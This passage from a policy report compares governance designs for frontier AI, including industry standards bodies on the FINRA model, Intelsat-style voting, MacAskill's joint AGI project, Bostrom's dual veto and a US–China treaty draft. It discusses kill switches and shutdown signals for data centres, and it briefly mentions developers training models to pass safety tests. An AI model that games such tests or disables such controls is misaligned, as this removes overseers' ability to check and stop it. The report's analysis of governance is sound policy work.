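The FAA's record also shows that a formal power to block is not enough when the regulator depends on the company to tell it about dangers. The FAA had authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing staff gave the FAA misleading information about a new flight-control system. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for twenty months.

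### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published the second of the three plans, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposes a standards body funded mostly by the industry, with independent experts on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily share models with it up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

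Under the plan, companies would keep nearly all their control at first and lose much of it later. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were ready. Making them compulsory would probably take an act of Congress, and a company comfortable with voluntary testing could lobby against the change. Companies would also help write the early tests, though Hassabis wants the body to develop secret ones later so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

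Demis Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the U.S.-led global AI watchdog he called for would be at work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported growing support for the idea a week later. In the accord they signed in September, the companies promised to meet about standards but did not create a standards body with power over them.

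### How the SEC controls FINRA

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. Thomas says it has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or ban them from the business.

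FINRA writes the rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that can overrule it. FINRA must submit a major rule change to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

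An agency's power to add to or delete from a rule matters more than its power to approve one. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strict a safety test is. The industry wants 30, the supervising agency wants 80, and the present rule is 40. If the agency can only approve or reject the industry's proposals, the industry can keep the rule at 40 by proposing nothing stricter. The industry then has a veto over stricter rules, although the agency appears to be in charge. If the agency can rewrite the rule, it can raise the level to 80.

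Rewriting a rule takes work, so the industry can get away with proposing a weaker rule than the agency would write. If the agency dislikes that work as much as a loss of 10 points, the industry can propose 70 and the agency will accept it. The rule is then 30 points stricter than before, even though the agency wrote nothing. The SEC's power can therefore affect FINRA's rules even if the SEC seldom uses it.

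The SEC's authority has limits. In 1988 it changed the rules of the stock exchanges, which it supervises under the same law, to protect shareholders' voting rights. Two years later, a federal appeals court struck down the change because it went beyond the law's purposes. The SEC also faces a deadline on FINRA's proposals, which take effect without its approval if it doesn't decide within about eight months. Under OpenAI's plan, the industry also gets its way if the government is too slow, but the result is a release without a rule rather than a new rule.

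Thomas proposes a version for AI in which Congress would require companies to join an industry body and create a new agency to supervise it. The agency would have the final say over rules and punishments, partly because courts do not let private groups govern others without public supervision. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI body might likewise need a government official to confirm an urgent ban on a model.

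| Design | Can a company refuse? | Who writes the detailed rules? | Who chooses the checker? | Can others stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes | The companies | The company | No |
| California's SB 813 | Yes | State agency and assessors | Probably the company | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | The company | No audit required | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Independent experts | Usually the company | Not under the code |
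| EU AI Act | Only by leaving the market | EU legislators and standards bodies | The Commission can choose its own | Yes, usually afterwards |
| Federal evaluation by CAISI | No | Congress and CAISI | The government, but the company for yearly audits | No |
| Standards body, voluntary stage | Yes | The body, with company help | The body | No |
| Standards body, compulsory stage | No | The body | The body | Yes |
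| AI version of FINRA | No | Industry body, subject to an agency | Mostly the industry body | Yes |
| Aviation-style regulation | No | The government | Not settled | Yes |

Axios reports a common suspicion that AI companies propose to give up so much because they expect rules that they can easily meet and smaller competitors cannot. Companies also gain by making the first proposal, because legislators who start from it have to argue for any change. Amodei's plan includes a power to block releases and OpenAI's blueprint does not, so a legislator's starting point determines whether they have to argue for removing that power or for adding it.

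### Expertise, speed and capture

AI companies have much of the knowledge that a regulator needs, including how they trained a model and what it did in early tests, and they pay salaries that governments can seldom match. Thomas argues that an industry body could use its members' fees to hire people with this knowledge and borrow safety staff from the companies. It could also update a test at once, while Congress may take years to pass a law. If membership were compulsory, a careful company would no longer lose business to one that skipped the tests.

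Thomas also points to the nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. American reactors became more reliable in the following decades. But a federal regulator with the power to shut them down also oversaw them during that time, so the industry body was not solely responsible for the improvement.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows the risk of letting an industry body police its own members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq market, where member dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the shares, the dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at the expense of investors. Christie and Schultz were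 the first to notice the pattern, and they did so with public data. The SEC later found that the association had not supervised the dealers properly and made it give the public more seats on its board.

A government regulator can fail too. Bernie Madoff, a broker and former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a huge fraud that both FINRA and the SEC missed, despite detailed warnings to the SEC. Thomas concludes that capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is a risk in any system, but he expects a small AI industry to be easier to watch than thousands of brokers.

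The small number of companies also makes each one harder to resist. If FINRA's 3,000 members paid equal fees, each would provide about 0.03 per cent of the budget. Twelve AI companies paying equal fees would each provide more than 8 per cent, and in practice the largest would probably provide much more. Thomas would give every company a seat on the board. With twelve companies, the board would need at least thirteen independent directors to have the independent majority that the SEC requires of FINRA. Many of the people qualified to fill those seats have worked for the companies, own their shares or hope to work for them later.

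Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' help only if governments and civil society take part in setting the standards and the standards are enforceable. Companies could then contribute their expertise without having the final say. For example, a regulator could ask Anthropic's engineers how to test for biological risks, then have people chosen by neither company test Google's models. The paper discloses that Google and Meta are donors to Brookings.

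## Vetoes for leading states in plans for international control of AI

It is hard to impose international rules on the governments that could bind AI companies. Other countries may want a say in what American or Chinese developers build, but neither the United States nor China has to give them one. Plans for international control therefore often offer the leading states a veto. One of the most detailed plans takes its voting rules from Intelsat, a satellite consortium in which the United States began with an absolute veto and gave it up nine years later.

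### Intelsat

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat in August 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains that the Americans had the technology and money to build the network alone. They wanted partners because a shared system would win them more friends in the Cold War, and because other countries had to build the ground stations or at least permit them.

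Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 61 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could fall to 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent, but no further. (Forethought gives the first share as 60.1 per cent, but that could have fallen to 49.9, below the minimum of 50.5 that it also gives.)

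The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the governing committee to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters. The United States had 61 votes, a majority by itself, and the other members had 39 between them, so they could pass nothing without it. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in total, so the United States needed 12.5 votes from other members to pass them.

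Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points together, which left 30.5 for the Europeans. The United States therefore needed some European votes to pass a major decision, and the Europeans could block one by voting together. But for the first global network, the margin required for decisions on satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches dropped to 8.5 points after sixty days, which the other three allies could supply without the Europeans. The Europeans could therefore only delay those decisions, while the United States could block them indefinitely. The members seldom had to count votes, because they took most decisions unanimously.

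The Europeans accepted these terms because the agreement promised permanent ones later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. The founders hoped to have the permanent terms in force by 1970, but the terms took effect only in February 1973. The old rules applied in the meantime, so the United States could have gained by prolonging the talks. Instead it accepted a cap of 40 per cent on its votes. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, lost that job after a transition that ended in 1979.

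JAXA's *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the new voting rules, gives two ways to pass a substantive decision. At least four governors (members of the new board) could pass one with two-thirds of the votes. The United States, with 40 per cent, could block this because the others had only 60 per cent. But all the governors except three could also pass a decision, whatever their share of the votes, and this limited the American veto. On a board of 25, for example, 22 governors could defeat the United States and two allies.

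The United States gave up its absolute veto while its partners still depended on its rockets, which sceptics about vetoes would not expect. Europe had no comparable launcher until 1979. But the United States risked little, because its armed forces had their own satellites. It could also exert control outside the voting rules. When France and Germany wanted to launch a regional satellite, Symphonie, in 1974, they needed an American rocket, and the United States made them promise not to use the satellite commercially.

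### MacAskill's version for AI

MacAskill based a proposal on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. A joint project would hire one or more companies to build it. His draft treaty would require member states to get the project's approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the details are precise enough to test.

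The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that respect the project's limits. Other states and companies could buy the last 23 per cent in stages, though companies would get no votes. China could join, but MacAskill does not include it as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

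Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

| Who agrees | Share of votes | Can they pass an ordinary decision? | Can they pass a major decision? | Can they block a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Yes | No | Yes |
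| United States and the other eight founders | 67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | Up to 48 | No | No | Yes |
| Any four of the other founders | Less than 15 | No | No | Yes |

The allies could block a major decision, but they would have to coordinate. At least four founders other than the United States, or countries with more than a third of the votes, would have to refuse, whereas the United States could block a decision by itself. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include the size of training runs, so the allies could influence that only indirectly, through a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes.

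The figure of 52 per cent also depends on every other share carrying a vote. At the start, 23 per cent of the shares would be unsold. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and would meet the two-thirds rule alone. The same would happen later if companies, which cannot vote, bought at least 22 of the 23 points. Only the founders' condition would then restrain the United States, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits it. A final treaty would have to include that condition and specify how to count unsold and non-voting shares.

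### Enforcing the rules against the host

Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. Suppose AGI is nearly finished and an American president sends soldiers to take over the data centres there. The partners could propose a punishment, but the draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, so the United States could block it. In 1946, Baruch proposed that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. The treaty could likewise exclude the accused state's votes, in which case the partners would need 32 of the remaining 48. They would still need a way to make the United States comply.

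MacAskill mainly relies on technology for this. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. MacAskill adds "if technically feasible", which is a big condition because a model has to be in usable form while it runs, and whoever controls the building might copy it then. They might also disconnect the kill switches before anyone abroad could react.

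Invented numbers can illustrate how reliable the switches would have to be. Suppose cooperation is worth 52 to the United States, a successful seizure 90 and a failed one 20. If *s* is the chance that the partners shut the machines down in time, a seizure is worth 90(1 − *s*) + 20*s*, or 90 − 70*s*, which is less than cooperation only if *s* is above 0.54. To prefer cooperation, American leaders would have to believe that the switches would probably work, even though their own soldiers were guarding the machines.

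The partners could also apply economic pressure. Advanced chips cannot yet be made without machines from the Dutch company ASML. MacAskill suggests that partners could threaten to withhold such equipment, close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on it. But chips already in American data centres would keep working. Forethought concedes in its history that the United States could stop depending on allies once it owns enough chips to develop AGI, which is also when it would gain most from a seizure.

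MacAskill's treaty, like Intelsat's, would start with temporary terms. States would agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964, the Europeans could expect a stronger bargaining position later, but a state that controls AGI may have increased its lead by the time the talks begin. If the temporary terms applied until states agreed on new ones, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its 52 per cent by rejecting every alternative. It would then be much more entrenched than it ever was in Intelsat.

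### Bostrom's dual veto

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a project like MacAskill's would take too long to set up. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving development to companies that sell shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments. Either the company or its home country's government could block the development or sale of a product. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto" and expects it to make an extreme concentration of power less likely.

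In Tsebelis's model, a second veto changes nothing if both holders want the same outcome. A company and its home government may disagree about customers or secrecy, but both benefit from staying ahead of foreign rivals. If a project benefits both of them but is risky for the world, neither has much reason to stop it.

Foreign shareholders would have votes but rarely a veto. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special shares, some of which might go to the company's founders, carry 1,000 each. If 1 per cent of all shares were special and the rest were ordinary, the special shares would carry about 91 per cent of the votes.

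Bostrom also suggests a way to give foreign governments a shared veto through a kill switch. Each country in a group would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the machines would shut down if at least six countries stopped sending them. As with the 60-day limit on American wars, stopping is the default. Enforcement remains a problem because the host could still try to remove the device.

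Bostrom hopes that rich and influential Americans who owned shares would oppose such a seizure. He acknowledges that the government has many ways to pressure a company without seizing it. It can be the company's main customer, refuse security clearances, and use the Defense Production Act to make companies give its orders priority.

### The defence department and Anthropic

In early 2026, officials threatened to use some of these powers. Anthropic had a contract with the US defence department worth up to $200 million, and military staff used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic did not allow the model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

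In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. He warned that he might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy could exploit. Dario Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, accusing the company of trying to gain a veto over the military's operational decisions.

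Hegseth's objection has some force. Americans elect their president and Congress but not Anthropic's directors, and a commander cannot negotiate with a supplier in the middle of a battle. But here the state was the party that the limits would bind, and it wanted none beyond the law, which it partly controls. The department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, and the president can veto a stricter statute. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered personal data that the government may legally buy.

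Anthropic's veto covered only its own model, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the same night. OpenAI said it shared the concerns about surveillance and weapons, but the wording it published ruled out AI-directed autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department could therefore relax this limit by changing its policy. Bostrom had noted in 2025 that when one of several competing companies refuses to make a product, another may make it instead. If there were only one AGI company, its refusal would have far more effect, but the government would also have a stronger reason to take over the company.

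Anthropic sued over the government's measures. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. Neither ruling addressed who should set the limits on military AI.

### A treaty with two veto holders

A treaty could also limit what every state and company may build, instead of creating a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. Inspectors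 would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Each would begin with a veto, because a majority on a council of two requires both votes. Scher and colleagues defend this partly with the sceptics' argument that decision-making should reflect the two countries' actual power over AI. They add that a small council can change the rules faster. The council could admit other powerful states later, but most countries would have to obey its rules without having a seat, and might face sanctions if they refused.

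Once the ban was in force, each government could use its veto to stop the other from loosening it. But better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of computing. If they tripled what it could achieve every year, then after two years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ operations today. The treaty would restrict research on such algorithms, though some progress might continue. If lowering the limit then needed both governments' consent, a government that wanted more powerful AI could get it by vetoing the reduction.

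Neither the United States nor China could rely on the council to punish the other. The treaty would instead support their separate efforts to check compliance, so each could discover a breach itself and decide how to respond. The veto would matter less because either government could impose sanctions without a council vote. Smaller members would be more exposed, since they have fewer ways to detect or punish a breach by a great power.

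A state could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year's warning is therefore useful, provided the departing state keeps to the limits until the year ends.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Either side could leave START on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". In a treaty between two rivals, such a right to leave works much like a veto. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

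START was also due to end after fifteen years unless the two sides extended it. An end date lets each party veto the continuation of the limits without announcing that it wants to leave. Without an end date, a dissatisfied party has to withdraw openly and explain why. This might deter a government that cares about its reputation, though it could easily justify withdrawing if its rival seemed to be cheating.

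### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from any such treaty. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

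The dialogue between the US and China is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. It has no draft rule that either government could block, unlike the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. But even with the planned incident channel, someone has to decide when an incident is serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

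Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If they do not agree on a threshold, each could keep an embarrassing accident secret by deciding that it was minor.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the limited results in September might be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that hopes to win the race has little reason to accept a binding limit, even with a veto over later changes.

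The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the next steps in November, before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Shared testing methods might be the most useful of these for a later treaty, because the two governments could not agree to limit dangerous capabilities without agreeing how to measure them.
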